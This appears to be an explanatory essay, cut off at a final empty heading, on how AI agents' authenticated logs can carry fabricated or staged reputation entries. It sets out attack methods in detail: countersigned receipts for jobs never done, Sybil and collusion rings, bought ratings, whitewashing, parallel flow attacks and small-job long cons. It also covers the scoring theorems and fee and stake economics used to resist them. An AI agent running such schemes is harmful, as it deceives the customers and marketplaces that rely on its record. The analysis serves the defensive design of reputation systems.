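# Reputation farming and collusive fabrication of favorable entries in authenticated logs

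## What an authenticated log proves about an interaction

In an authenticated log, every entry carries a digital signature and cryptographic hashes link the entries, so anyone who checks the log can detect later changes. Developers of AI agents (programs that use a language model to call tools, buy services and take on jobs) are building such logs to document what an agent did. A log of finished jobs can also serve as a reputation, which new customers check when deciding whether to hire the agent.

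Standing of that kind is worth money, so people try to manufacture it. Reputation farming means building standing through cheap, staged or low-value interactions to use it for something more valuable. A fabricated entry is a validly signed entry about an interaction that did not happen, or that the parties staged to earn reputation. Neither requires breaking the cryptography, because an agent's principal, the person or organization that controls the agent, normally also controls its signing key and can use it to sign false entries.

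### What each mechanism establishes

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one secret and publishes the other, and anyone with the public key can confirm that someone with the secret key signed exactly these bytes. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, writes that a signature does not establish the signer's intent, honesty or legal responsibility, and that a valid signature can come from a compromised key.

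A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Changing even one letter changes the fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to find two files with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so an edited entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. A verifier can therefore check that the entries are unaltered and in their original order, except possibly at the end, where no later entry exists to expose a change. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this on their own logging system by tampering with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at every position except the final entry.

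In a Merkle tree, the log's software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, represents the whole log. With four entries whose hashes are h0 to h3, the root is H(H(h0, h1), H(h2, h3)). To show that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies h3 and H(h0, h1). The verifier computes h2 from the entry, combines it with the two supplied values and compares the result with the published root. The supplied values are the inclusion proof, which needs only about twenty hashes for a log of a million entries. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs of website certificates. It also defines a consistency proof, about as short, that lets a verifier check that today's log begins with yesterday's log unchanged. In the tampering test by Bindschaedler and colleagues,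 adding the tree exposed the altered last entry too.

A dishonest operator can still keep two versions of the log, each internally consistent, and show them to different readers. In the same test, neither the chain nor the tree detected this in any of ten attempts, but all ten were detected once the system published its roots on a public blockchain. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities “Honest or Bust” with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, had proposed another remedy, in which independently run servers, called witnesses, sign each new statement from the log before readers accept it. A reader who finds enough of their signatures learns that many parties saw the same log.

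Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, a witness vouches only for the log's correct append-only operation. In November 2022, a participant on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, pointed out that a single witness can report only that nobody has shown it a conflicting version, so a reader needs several independent witnesses. Syta and colleagues did not expect witnesses to spot every false statement immediately, since sometimes only the signer has the information needed to judge it. Similarly, a trusted timestamp shows only that the record existed by a certain date, not when the event happened.

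### A receipt for a job nobody did

Suppose agent A sells translations and agent B buys them. They produce a receipt stating that A translated a forty-page contract for B and that B was satisfied, although A translated nothing. The receipt has the usual fields, similar to those that *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives for a tool call: an identifier, the task name, a hash of the input, a hash of the output, a timestamp and a duration. A computes the two hashes from a contract and a translation it found online. Both agents sign the receipt and submit it to a public log.

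The log's software only has to verify the signatures and append the entry. Under the SCITT architecture, a general specification for logs of signed statements that the RFC Editor published in June 2026, a log must verify the signature and authenticate the issuer, but validating the content is optional. Witnesses confirm that entries have been added to the log but not changed or removed. On Friday a third agent, C, needs a translator and looks A up. Both signatures are valid, the inclusion proof leads to the root, a consistency proof connects Monday's root with Friday's, enough witnesses have signed, and the timestamp is valid. Every check passes because each one only compares bytes with other bytes, and none covers the job itself. If C asks to see the translation, A sends the file it hashed on Monday, and the hash matches.

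A second signature does help against an agent that invents its history alone. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) builds a protocol in which the service that receives an agent's call signs the receipt with a key the agent never holds. The design assumes that at least one of the services is honest. Figuera concedes that the protocol cannot detect fabricated interactions if all the services collude with the agent's operator, as B does. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for blockchain infrastructure on which agents trade, describes the attack with a single principal behind both signatures. The principal's agents cannot forge an outsider's signature, but they can exchange synthetic interactions with each other until one of them passes the minimum score that outside customers require.

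Certificate logs cope with false entries better than this because the owner of a website has every reason to watch for false certificates that name it. Laurie and colleagues claim only that their logs let interested parties notice wrongly issued certificates, not that the logs prevent them. The receipt between A and B names only A and B, so no third party has cause to search for it and complain, and the eventual victim does not yet know that A exists. The log does preserve evidence against the pair, because if someone later establishes that the job never happened, neither can easily deny having signed. In this sense, transparency does not prevent dishonest issuers "but it holds them accountable", as the SCITT specification puts it. This accountability depends on the issuers still being findable and still caring about the names they signed with.

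NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) records an agent's run at the boundary of the system (model calls, tool calls, effects on files and networks) and seals the recording with a signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. In tests, its verification rejected all three kinds of tampering tried. But the paper states that a verifier has to trust several things, including the software that captures the run and whoever keeps the signing key. A keyholder can sign a record "asserting something false, and no amount of downstream verification detects it". Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls the result "conditional verifiability", meaning that the system detects later changes made by anyone outside the trusted group. A reputation farmer who runs the software and holds the key belongs to that group, so verification would not detect false entries the farmer signs.

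The evaluation of NovaFabric revealed a false record that nobody had meant to write. When the system replays an old run, it can substitute stored answers for live ones, and one field in the replay record counts the substituted tool answers. The software was substituting none, but it filled the field with the number of tool calls in the original run and put a valid seal on the wrong figure. Checking the seal could not have revealed the error. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has since corrected the counter.

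Bindschaedler and colleagues protect log entries written before an attacker takes over the agent's computer. They explicitly do not guarantee that entries written afterwards are true. If a reputation farmer controls the computer from the start, this means that none of the entries are guaranteed to be true.

### Integrity, completeness and genuineness

The example depends on confusing three properties. Integrity means that an entry is unchanged since it was signed. Completeness means that nothing is missing from the log. Genuineness means that the interaction took place as recorded, between parties who were not secretly working together. Signatures, hash chains, Merkle trees and witnesses provide strong evidence of integrity but mostly do not establish completeness or genuineness. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) grades integrity on a four-step scale (no protection, append-only,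 hash-chained, signed), and the receipt in the example would get the top grade even though the translation never took place. The paper separately measures how many of an agent's actions are logged.

Completeness matters to reputation because the entries an agent would like to lose are its failures. Bindschaedler and colleagues name completeness as an explicit non-goal: if an action bypasses the recorder, the recorder never captures it, and the log gives no sign of the gap. NovaFabric's guarantee likewise excludes runs that never entered its log. Brömme proposes a simple measure of coverage,

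C = M / N,

where N is the number of events that should have produced an entry and M the number of those that did. The difficulty lies in N. Suppose a marketplace's own order book shows fifty orders for an agent and the log contains forty of them, all successful. Coverage is 0.8, and a customer should ask about the other ten. Someone who counted the orders from the log itself would arrive at forty out of forty. Brömme therefore insists that N come from an independent source, and even a coverage of 1 leaves open whether something happened off the system.

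A genuine interaction is one that actually happened between independent parties, and both conditions are hard to prove. NovaFabric can require one key to propose a change and a different key to approve it, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that one person can hold both keys. He also acknowledges that NovaFabric's capture figures come from records that NovaFabric itself wrote, so they establish only internal consistency. A companion study of a separate deployment provides better evidence. It compared the system's records with the model provider's own ledger of calls and found exact agreement across thirteen time intervals. Because the provider kept that ledger for its own purposes, the match is much stronger evidence than a receipt countersigned by an accomplice.

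### Four routes to undeserved standing

The example of A and B is the crudest case. Other ways of gaining undeserved standing involve less lying, and one involves none.

The most familiar scheme is praise from one's own Sybil identities, which are multiple identities secretly controlled by the same principal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that uses identities A, B and C to report good experiences with its own identity D. The jobs in such reports may be invented or real. In a simulation in *Internet 3.0* (2025), a proposal for ranking agents, a small clique inflated its apparent importance by calling its own members often. Those calls took place within the simulated market, so a log of them would have been accurate line by line. Every Sybil scheme, however, falsely implies that the caller and the called are independent of each other.

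Separate principals can also collude by praising each other. For example, two companies might agree that their agents will give each other top marks. A search for common ownership finds nothing because the companies are distinct, and the agents may well do real work for each other. Some of these arrangements include sham jobs and so contain plainly false statements. In others, the only false statement is the rating, which expresses an opinion its author did not hold, and the log cannot show whether the opinion was sincere. Both this arrangement and the Sybil scheme produce a collusion ring, a group of identities, under one principal or several, that give each other favorable entries.

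Praise bought from real customers is even closer to the truth. A real customer pays for a real purchase, and the seller later refunds part of the price in exchange for a five-star rating. The rating is false if the customer was disappointed, but if the customer was satisfied, every statement in the entry is true and it misleads only by omitting the refund. Either way, the entry fails the test of genuineness because the buyer and seller were secretly acting together when they wrote it.

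An agent can farm a reputation through cheap, real work without making any false statements. It could complete two hundred one-dollar jobs, promptly and well, for customers it has never met, then accept a job with five thousand dollars paid in advance and disappear. Its entries would have integrity, its log might be complete, and all two hundred interactions would be genuine. The last customer's mistake is to assume that an agent that behaved well when cheating would have gained it a dollar will also behave well when cheating would gain it thousands. Even a perfect method for detecting fabricated entries would not prevent this. Preventing it takes some rule about how much a small success should count toward a large job, or about what the agent stands to lose.

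### When identities cost nothing

If an agent cheats, the log preserves its bad record. Its principal can respond by whitewashing, or dropping that identity and starting again under a new one. The old entries remain unaltered under a key that nobody uses any more. Each key's history may therefore be complete without giving a customer the principal's full history, which is the one the customer cares about.

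How often these schemes are profitable depends on how much effort or money a new identity takes, and in many agent systems it takes almost none. NovaFabric, for instance, supports identities that consist of a public key and require no registry lookup. An ordinary computer can generate such a key in a fraction of a second. A Sybil scheme can therefore add fake customers with almost no effort, and a ring of separate principals can discard any member that attracts suspicion. When the agent with the two hundred small jobs finally cheats, it only has to do two hundred more under a new identity to rebuild its reputation. Free identities help least with bought praise, because real customers still have to be paid, though a seller who can create fake ones has less reason to pay them.

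Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers evidence that identities are already easy to create. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that security researchers could trace its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human principals, or roughly 88 agents for each. The report treats this as some evidence of fabricated identities. That caution seems right, because one person may openly run many agents for honest reasons, and the ratio does not show how many of them vouched for one another. More direct evidence about ratings comes from the Ethereum registries of ERC-8004, a standard for publishing the identity, reputation and validation of AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that feedback flagged as coming from Sybil identities affected 81% of the rated agents there that had a valid registration and offered an actual service.

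## Proofs about reputation scores when identities are free

If nobody can tell which keys belong to the same principal, a marketplace might look for a way to compute scores that makes extra keys useless. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the early 2000s, mostly for file-sharing networks. Some of their proofs show that no such method exists and others provide one, depending on their assumptions.

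Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether the participants in a network can find out for themselves that two identities belong to two principals. In his model they know each other only through messages and may use cryptography, but no central authority certifies anyone. A participant can still test for resources by sending every identity a hard puzzle at the same moment and accepting those that answer in time, since one computer can solve only so many puzzles at once. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the network has to admit can pass off ρ identities (rounded down), so a server forty times as powerful as the weakest admissible laptop can pass off forty. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each and pass off any number of identities. If any q accepted identities can admit a newcomer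 by vouching for it, q accomplices can also admit as many invented newcomers as they like. Douceur concluded that without a central authority Sybil attacks are always possible, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

Later authors mostly stopped trying to count principals. They took the identities as given and asked what a scoring rule could do with them.

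### Copying the network

A reputation function takes a graph and returns a score for every node. The nodes are identities, and a weighted link from one node to another records how much good feedback the first has given the second. An authenticated log supplies such a graph, with keys for nodes and signed entries for links. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on the nodes' names. Average star ratings, counts of finished jobs and ordinary PageRank (Google's original method of ranking web pages by the links they receive) are all symmetric.

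Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, except trivial ones that give every node the same score. Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, sketches the argument. Suppose agent A ranks below agent W. A's principal creates a Sybil copy of every other node in the network and reproduces every link. If a customer H praised W, the copy of H praises the copy of W, and if H praised A, the copy of H also praises A. A then links to the copies in the same way it links to the originals, which creates two identical networks joined at A. W and its copy now have equivalent positions, so a symmetric function must give them the same score, and A's principal controls an identity that ranks as high as W.

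The principal never has to alter anything an honest party signed, because every new link comes from A or from one of the copies. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, which holds even if the attacker may add only one extra node instead of copying the entire network.

The proof assumes that the function's output does not depend on the names of the identities. Tang uses "symmetric" for a slightly different condition, that everyone sees the same score. A marketplace could show everyone the same score but compute it starting from a list of approved identities. The theorem would not apply, because a copy of an approved identity is not on the list. But drawing up the list requires a central authority, which Douceur's participants did without.

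### Scoring from one customer's position

Cheng and Friedman avoided this problem by letting each observer compute its own scores, starting from itself. An attacker can copy every node in the network, including customer C, but C knows which node is the original and computes its scores from there.

Maximum flow is the best-known scoring rule of this kind. Each link from one party to another has a capacity equal to the value of the work the first has bought from the second and found satisfactory. For example, customer C has bought $10 worth from H and $4 worth from J, both honest. H has bought $3 worth from A, and J has bought $2 worth from A. C has never dealt with A. C's score for A is the most trust that can flow from C to A without exceeding the capacity of any link. Here $3 can flow through H and $2 through J, so A scores 5.

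A's principal now creates three Sybil identities, which praise A and each other for $1,000 apiece in properly signed entries. Trust that starts at C can reach A and its Sybil identities only over the links that lead into that group, and those still have capacities of 3 and 2. The new links all lie within the group, so they can move trust around but cannot bring any more in. A still scores 5, and would even with a million Sybil identities. Mathematicians call the division between this group and C, H and J a cut, and a classical theorem states that the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. Only H and J can raise the limit, by extending more trust to A or to one of its other identities.

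Maximum flow is therefore value-sybilproof, meaning that an attacker cannot raise its score by adding identities. Sources disagree on whether it is also rank-sybilproof, meaning that the attacker cannot use extra identities to overtake anyone either. It is not according to Loiseau's notes, but it is according to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021). A small example supports Loiseau. Suppose C trusts A directly for 5 and W directly for 2, and A vouches for W with another 5. W scores 7 and A scores 5. If A instead vouches for W through a second identity that receives no trust, W drops to 2 and A overtakes it, although A's own score is still 5.

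PathRank, which scores nodes by the length of the shortest path from the observer, has both properties. The shortest path to a node nearer than the attacker cannot run through the attacker, so the attacker cannot push that node down. But PathRank ignores all evidence off the shortest path. Tang found more generally that reputation functions that resist manipulation tend to use less of the available information. Both rules also disadvantage honest newcomers, because a good agent that nobody in C's network has hired is as invisible to C as a fake one.

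### Many identities, one allowance

The cut argument limits each score but not their sum. Suppose A signs entries stating that it has bought $5 worth of good work from each of its three Sybil identities. C computes the maximum flow to the first Sybil and gets 5, since trust can run through H and J to A and then to the Sybil. C also gets 5 for the second and third. Each result is correct on its own because the calculation assumes that the whole $5 is available for that identity. If C then advances $5 to A and each of the three Sybils, it can lose $20 on the basis of $5 worth of real work. With m Sybil identities, the exposure is 5(m + 1) dollars. This is the parallel attack, which Stannat and colleagues identify as the reason maximum flow can be value-sybilproof and still allow unlimited losses.

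The attack matters most in systems where a good score entitles its holder to something that runs out. Accounting mechanisms are the standard case. They score each participant by the work it has done for others minus the work it has received, in networks where no money changes hands. Seuken, Tang and Parkes (2010), in *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems*, analyzed one called BarterCast, built into the file-sharing program Tribler. In essence, participant i scores participant j as

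score = MF(j, i) − MF(i, j),

where MF(x, y) is the maximum flow of work from x to y. In one of their examples, three users had each done ten units of work for i, and j falsely reported having done ten units for each of the three. Its score rose from 0 to 30. The three users could not contradict the report, because nothing had happened for them to report on.

Requiring both parties' signatures in the log would stop that lie. So does Seuken and colleagues' remedy, Drop-Edge, in which i ignores all reports from the current applicants for its work. Drop-Edge loses little information in a large network. With 50 applicants among 100,000 users, i keeps more than 99.95% of an applicant's net work on average, before it runs the flow calculation. Neither measure stops a participant from vouching for its own Sybil identities while it is not applying for anything.

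Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, then proved that no accounting mechanism can close this gap if it meets four conditions:

- Identities with no recorded dealings do not affect anyone else's score.
- Apart from their recorded dealings, the observer treats all other identities alike.
- In at least some situation, one report from a known neighbor lifts a stranger above the default score.
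- Nobody gains by misreporting their own dealings.

Under these conditions an attacker always has a "strongly beneficial" attack. The attacker either consumes work without doing any in return, or repeats the attack so that the ratio of work consumed to work done grows without limit. An attack is weakly beneficial if the attacker gains from it but that ratio stays below some fixed number. For the proof, suppose j has done some work for i. An honest stranger k now works for j, and j reports it. By the third condition k's score rises, and the proof assumes it rises far enough for i to serve k. If a Sybil identity takes k's place, i must treat it exactly as it treated k, by the second condition, and j loses nothing by making the report, by the fourth. So i works for an identity that has never done any work for anyone.

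This is hard to escape because the third condition describes a property that is desirable in a marketplace. A scoring rule that lets a single good reference help an honest newcomer also lets a fabricated one help a fake identity.

Seuken and Parkes tried requiring more references. Their "K-elimination wrapper" recomputes every score with each possible group of up to K identities removed, and keeps the lowest result. This prevents strongly beneficial attacks by anyone with K or fewer Sybil identities, provided each identity's influence depends on work it has actually done. They suggest K = 2 for a setting where people have one internet address at home and another at work and would have to pay for a third. But if partners meet at random, the chance that an honest participant has K references falls exponentially with K. The computation also grows quickly, with about half a million groups to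 remove for 1,000 identities and K = 2. And where keys are free, an attacker will create more than K identities to get around the limit.

### Counting the attacker's work

Stannat and colleagues objected that Seuken and Parkes's 2011 proof set the cost of the attack at zero, although j could vouch for the Sybil identity only because j had earlier done real work for i. Counting that work makes the cost positive, so the single-Sybil attack in the proof is weakly beneficial at best. Stannat and colleagues report that Seuken and Parkes agreed.

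They define the profit of an attack as the total score that all honest participants give to all the attacker's identities. The cost is the total score that honest participants would give to a single node made by merging those identities, which removes the links among them. An attack is strongly beneficial if profit divided by cost grows without limit as the number of Sybil identities rises.

Stannat and colleagues also proved a new impossibility theorem that limits how much this helps. It replaces the condition about a single report with the slightly stronger condition that adding a second Sybil identity beside the first must not lower the first one's score. Maximum flow meets this condition. The parallel attack then multiplies the attacker's profit without requiring any work for honest parties beyond what the attacker originally did. Stannat and colleagues also describe a serial attack,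 in which each Sybil identity vouches for the next one in a chain.

The positive theorem assumes the opposite of these conditions. A scoring rule resists strongly beneficial attacks if, among other things, any number of Sybil identities side by side score no more in total than one would alone, and the total score along a chain stays bounded however long the chain gets. The theorem also requires limits on how scores combine over several paths and on how much trust one node can pass along, and it requires that no one earn a positive score without some path of recorded work from the observer. The proof also uses a condition that the theorem as stated omits, which is that the second identity in a chain scores no higher than the first. Rules based on random walks meet the two main conditions, on side-by-side identities and on chains, more easily than maximum flow does.

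The theorem has two limitations. First, it is about scores, so it applies to actual work only if scores are a fair proxy for what an attacker can take. This fails for personalized PageRank, which starts its walks from the observer. Its scores can never exceed 1, which makes it safe by that measure, but an attacker can still extract unlimited work with one Sybil identity and two heavily weighted links between the attacker and that identity. Second, a finite ratio may still be large. Stannat and colleagues argue that finiteness is enough to sustain a network, since anyone who wants to take infinitely much must also contribute infinitely much. That is reasonable for file sharing, but it offers little protection to a customer who loses fifty dollars for every dollar the attacker put in.

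Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, had already counted the attacker's earlier work in their revised definition, and they found a more intuitive repair. They distinguish strong transitive trust, under which a trusted participant can pass its standing on to any number of newcomers, from a weak form, under which it can pass it on to at least one. The strong form always permits strongly beneficial attacks, given conditions much like those of 2011. They built a mechanism for the weak form that resists such attacks. Each unit of work that A does for C adds a unit to A's power to recommend others, and each unit that C does for somebody on A's recommendation takes one away. In the parallel attack, the first few Sybil identities use up the allowance and the rest get nothing. Bazaar, a design for online marketplaces, also lets transactions tie up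 capacity.

Even so, A keeps its own standing after its recommendations run out. It could let its Sybil identities consume what the allowance permits and then claim work in its own name, so ten units of work might get it roughly twenty in return. Seuken and Parkes proved that any mechanism with even weak transitive trust that also gives people no reason to misreport must allow some weakly beneficial attack of this sort. A variant that deducts the Sybil identities' consumption from A's own score stops the attack. But it also lowers an honest A's score for every honest recommendation, so A does better to recommend no one.

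The proofs assume throughout that a new identity costs some tiny amount. If it cost nothing, an attacker could create endless identities, use each to collect the small favors the network gives strangers to get them started, and then abandon it.

### Settling for a limit

In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture that a reputation system can have at most two of three properties: it handles any kind of contribution, it relies on no trusted party, and it fully resists Sybil attacks. MeritRank gives up full resistance and aims to keep an attack's ratio of profit to cost below a constant that the designer can adjust.

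In the random-walk model, a walker starts from a trusted node and keeps following links, choosing among them in proportion to their weight. A node's score reflects how often walkers arrive. An attacker who praises fifty Sybil identities equally sends each of them a fiftieth of its walkers, so adding more identities in parallel does not raise their combined score. To limit chains and loops, each walk ends with probability α at every step. If α = 0.4, then of the walkers who reach the attacker, 60% go on to the first identity in a chain, 36% to the second and about 22% to the third. Even an infinitely long chain would collect only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times the attacker's own visits. A further rule, connectivity decay, cuts the score of any node that almost all walks reach through one intermediary, because a cluster of Sybil identities is typically connected to the rest of the network by a single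 link.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested this on nearly three years of activity in the forum of MakerDAO, which runs a cryptocurrency lending system. Their graph had 2,057 users and 35,853 links. They drew the attacker at random from the ten users with the highest reputation and let it repeat its attack every week after the first twenty. Ending walks early limited the attacker's gain, more so for random walks than for maximum flow, and connectivity decay reduced it further. Discounting old feedback, a popular idea for keeping agents from relying on their past reputation, increased the attacker's gain because it gives more weight to fresh entries, which the attacker can always produce.

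The protection makes the scores less accurate. Nasrulin and colleagues compared the scores with and without decay, and found that connectivity decay distorted them less than early stopping did. Connectivity decay would still most affect an honest newcomer introduced by a single sponsor, since that newcomer looks just like a Sybil identity in the graph.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) presents a protocol that tells users in each round whether to interact with one another. In its motivating game, players occasionally get a chance to do someone a favor and can hardly tell whether others have done favors for them. The protocol lets honest users deal with each other reliably, limits the damage that each malicious or incompetent user does over time, and comes close to the best collective result. This holds for every group of honest users at once, including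 groups with incompatible tastes, so no single ranking has to suit everybody.

In exchange for this guarantee, honest users have some bad interactions. In the worst case, the loss per user grows more slowly than the average number of interactions per user and does not depend on how many users there are. If the loss grew with the square root, for instance, a user would lose the equivalent of 10 interactions out of 100, but only 100 out of 10,000. The guarantee is therefore most useful to people who trade often. A customer who hires once, for a large job, has no other interactions over which to spread a loss. There is also still a reason to keep identities scarce, because the guarantee limits the damage per malicious user and one principal can act as many users.

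### Separate firms in collusion

None of these scoring rules uses information about who owns a key, which is partly a strength against collusion rings. The cut argument holds whether the identities on the far side belong to one principal or to twenty. Stannat and colleagues' positive theorem also covers attacks in which many of the identities have done real work for honest parties, which is how a ring of separate firms appears in the graph.

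Unlike Sybil identities, separate firms have each earned trust, and they can pool it. Suppose five independent translation firms have each done $5 worth of good work for honest customers whom C trusts amply, so each scores 5. If they agree to vouch for each other for $1,000, trust can reach any one of them through all five, and each scores 25 without doing any further work. Any one member can then win a job five times as large as its own record supports. Value-sybilproofness does not exclude this, because it concerns a single principal that adds identities. The ring as a whole still cannot draw in more than the $25 that honest customers extended to it, provided the marketplace deducts what it has already risked.

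Bribery does more damage than Sybil identities because it moves the cut. In the first example A scored 5, of which 3 came through H. Suppose H, whom C trusts for 10, sells A a reference worth 10 or more. H is now on A's side of the cut, and the links that cross it are the one from C to H, worth 10, and the one from J to A, worth 2. A's score rises to 12. A million Sybil identities could not have raised it that far, and nothing in the graph distinguishes the corrupt reference from an honest one.

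### An attacker who works first

The agent that does two hundred one-dollar jobs well and then disappears with a $5,000 advance needs no Sybil identities. In the theorems, links to honest customers are what an attack requires, and the theorems are not meant to prevent anyone from earning them. In the MakerDAO test, the attacker was already among the most respected users, but Nasrulin and colleagues counted only the reputation of its Sybil identities as profit. They left out whatever the attacker might have done with its own reputation.

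The theory suggests that capacities should measure the value of past work, not the number of good ratings, and that a customer should never advance more than the flow. At most $200 of trust can then reach the agent, so the customer will refuse the $5,000 job. The rule must also deduct trust already in use. Otherwise the agent could mount a parallel attack with 24 Sybil identities, taking $200 under each of its 25 names for a total of $5,000.

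With both parts of the rule in place, the agent can steal about as much as it has earned honestly. That is close to a full solution in the file-sharing models, where work is unpaid, because someone who gives 200 units and takes 200 has gained nothing by cheating. In a market, customers paid for the two hundred jobs, so the agent has already covered its costs by the time it cheats. The $200 it steals is profit, and whitewashing lets it repeat the scheme. To make the scheme unprofitable, the market needs an entry fee that the agent would have to pay again, a stake that it would lose, or future earnings that depend on its name.

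## Economic models of fees and stakes

A marketplace can charge a nonrefundable fee for entries or require agents to post a stake. A stake is money that an agent locks up as security and gets back unless someone establishes misconduct, in which case the marketplace slashes it, taking part or all. Economists have worked out how large a fee or stake has to be, mostly for agents that cheat their customers and less often for agents that fabricate customers.

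### The cost of one fake entry

Let c be what a faker spends on one fabricated entry and cannot recover, g the extra profit the entry brings, S the stake, and p the chance that the marketplace catches the entry and takes the whole stake. On average the faker gives up c + pS to gain g, so the entry does not pay if

c + pS > g, or equivalently S > (g − c) / p.

Suppose a fake entry costs $0.05 and brings in $2, and the marketplace catches one fake in ten. To make faking unprofitable, the stake has to exceed $1.95 / 0.1 = $19.50. That threshold falls to $3.90 if the marketplace catches half of all fakes and rises to $195 if it catches one in a hundred.

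The faker is assumed to keep the $2 even when caught. If the marketplace always deletes a detected fake before it earns anything, the faker gets the $2 only with probability 1 − p, and the required stake falls to $17.50. The reduction is small because the marketplace misses most fakes.

The unrecoverable cost c is usually far below the price on the receipt. When A pays its own Sybil identity $10 for a staged translation, the principal behind both identities keeps the $10, and only the marketplace's commission and any network fee count toward c. Two separate firms can get the same result if the payee privately returns the money.

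The gain g is harder to estimate because it varies from entry to entry. If customers require twenty good ratings before they offer a contract with a $500 profit, an agent that fakes all twenty gains nothing until the last one, which brings the full $500. A marketplace that bases its stake on the average gain of $25 per rating would not deter an agent that already has nineteen honest ratings and needs one more.

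### Fees and the value of a good name

With no stake, the condition reduces to c > g, so the fee alone must deter fabrication. Bhattacharjee and Goel studied this case in *Avoiding ballot stuffing in eBay-like reputation systems* (2005). In their simplified model, feedback is either good or bad, and a seller can stuff the ballot by arranging fake sales with colluding buyers. They derived an explicit relation between the transaction cost and the reputation premium (the advantage a seller gets from its good name) that must hold for ballot stuffing to be unprofitable. They concluded that a working reputation system needs transaction costs, and experiments on eBay supported this.

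An established eBay seller got prices 8.1% higher than new identities did, according to Harvard Magazine's *Integrity Has Its Price*. For a seller who expects to sell 500 items at $40 each, that premium would be worth $3.24 an item, or $1,620 in all. If 200 staged sales could create the same standing, the fee would have to exceed $8.10 per sale to make staging them unprofitable, but if it took 2,000, a fee just over 81 cents would be enough.

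The marketplace cannot tell staged sales from genuine ones, so it has to charge the fee on both. At $8.10 a sale, an honest seller would pay $4,050 on its 500 sales to protect a premium worth $1,620. Fees are therefore practical mainly where a good reputation takes many sales to build. A percentage commission has the further weakness that sellers can stage sales of cheap items. At 10%, 200 staged one-dollar sales would cost only $20. Weighting each rating by the item's price helps, but even at $40 an item, the commission on 200 staged sales is $800, still less than the premium.

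### Paying dues under a new name

An honest agent pays a per-identity fee once, while a cheat pays it every time it starts over under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation survives when starting over is free. In their model, players in a large population meet in random pairs each round, and each player cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but a player who takes a new name looks exactly like a newcomer.

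If names are permanent, players can punish a defector in the next round, and everybody does best by cooperating. If names are free, the defector returns under a new one. The players could agree that a single defection ends all cooperation forever, but then one malicious player, or one who defects by mistake, ends it for everyone.

Friedman and Resnick's alternative is to impose dues on newcomers in the form of worse treatment. Veterans with clean records sometimes defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway, and a cheat who changes names has to go through this again. Suppose one player in ten leaves after each round (α = 0.1), the population is very large and mistakes are very rare. A single betrayal gains 1 point. If veterans defect against newcomers about 58% of the time, a newcomer averages −0.05 points in the first round and a veteran averages 1.06 per round. A cheat who returns as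 a newcomer therefore expects 1.11 points less in the next round. Since the chance of still being in the game by then is 90%, the expected loss is 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1 point, which cancels the gain.

The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or 0.947 in this example. Over an average stay of ten rounds, each player loses about half a point. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where mistakes sometimes happen. Honest newcomers therefore lose something because other people can change names, whatever the rules are. For example, new eBay sellers may have to accept lower prices, and newcomers who trade playing cards online have to send their card first.

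The proof assumes that the public record is accurate and that partners are matched at random. Friedman and Resnick set aside whether players report truthfully. In a market where agents choose their partners, a newcomer can complete its dues period by trading with its own Sybil identities and meet its first real customer as a veteran. To overcome distrust of newcomers, a cheat then only has to stage the early entries. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) accordingly analyzes whitewashing and phantom feedback from fake identities as separate threats, with a model for each.

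An entry fee can replace the dues. In the example, it would have to be worth at least 1.11 points, and veterans could then treat newcomers well from the start. But in another of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones, so a fee large enough to deter the wealthy keeps out the poor. With α = 0.1, that fee would have to be about 111, while a poor player's entire stay is worth at most 10. Sharing the fees among all players would return the money on average, but players who expect to leave early would still lose money, and others would stay just to collect their share.

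Friedman and Resnick preferred a different remedy, which they call once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary checks each person's identity and certifies one pseudonym for them in each marketplace or forum. The person disguises the pseudonym's public key by multiplying it by a random number, the intermediary signs the disguised key, and the person removes the disguise. This leaves a valid signature on a key the intermediary has never seen. Players can then distrust every uncertified name and treat certified newcomers well.

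Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, reaches a similar conclusion for online discussion. In his model, communities with disposable identities must either tolerate more abuse or distrust newcomers, and making it harder to start over with a new identity reduces this tradeoff. In an agent market, issuing one certificate per principal would remove most Sybil identities and much of the whitewashing. It would not stop two certified firms from praising each other, and it would bring back the central authority that open agent systems are designed to avoid.

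### A reputation worth cashing in

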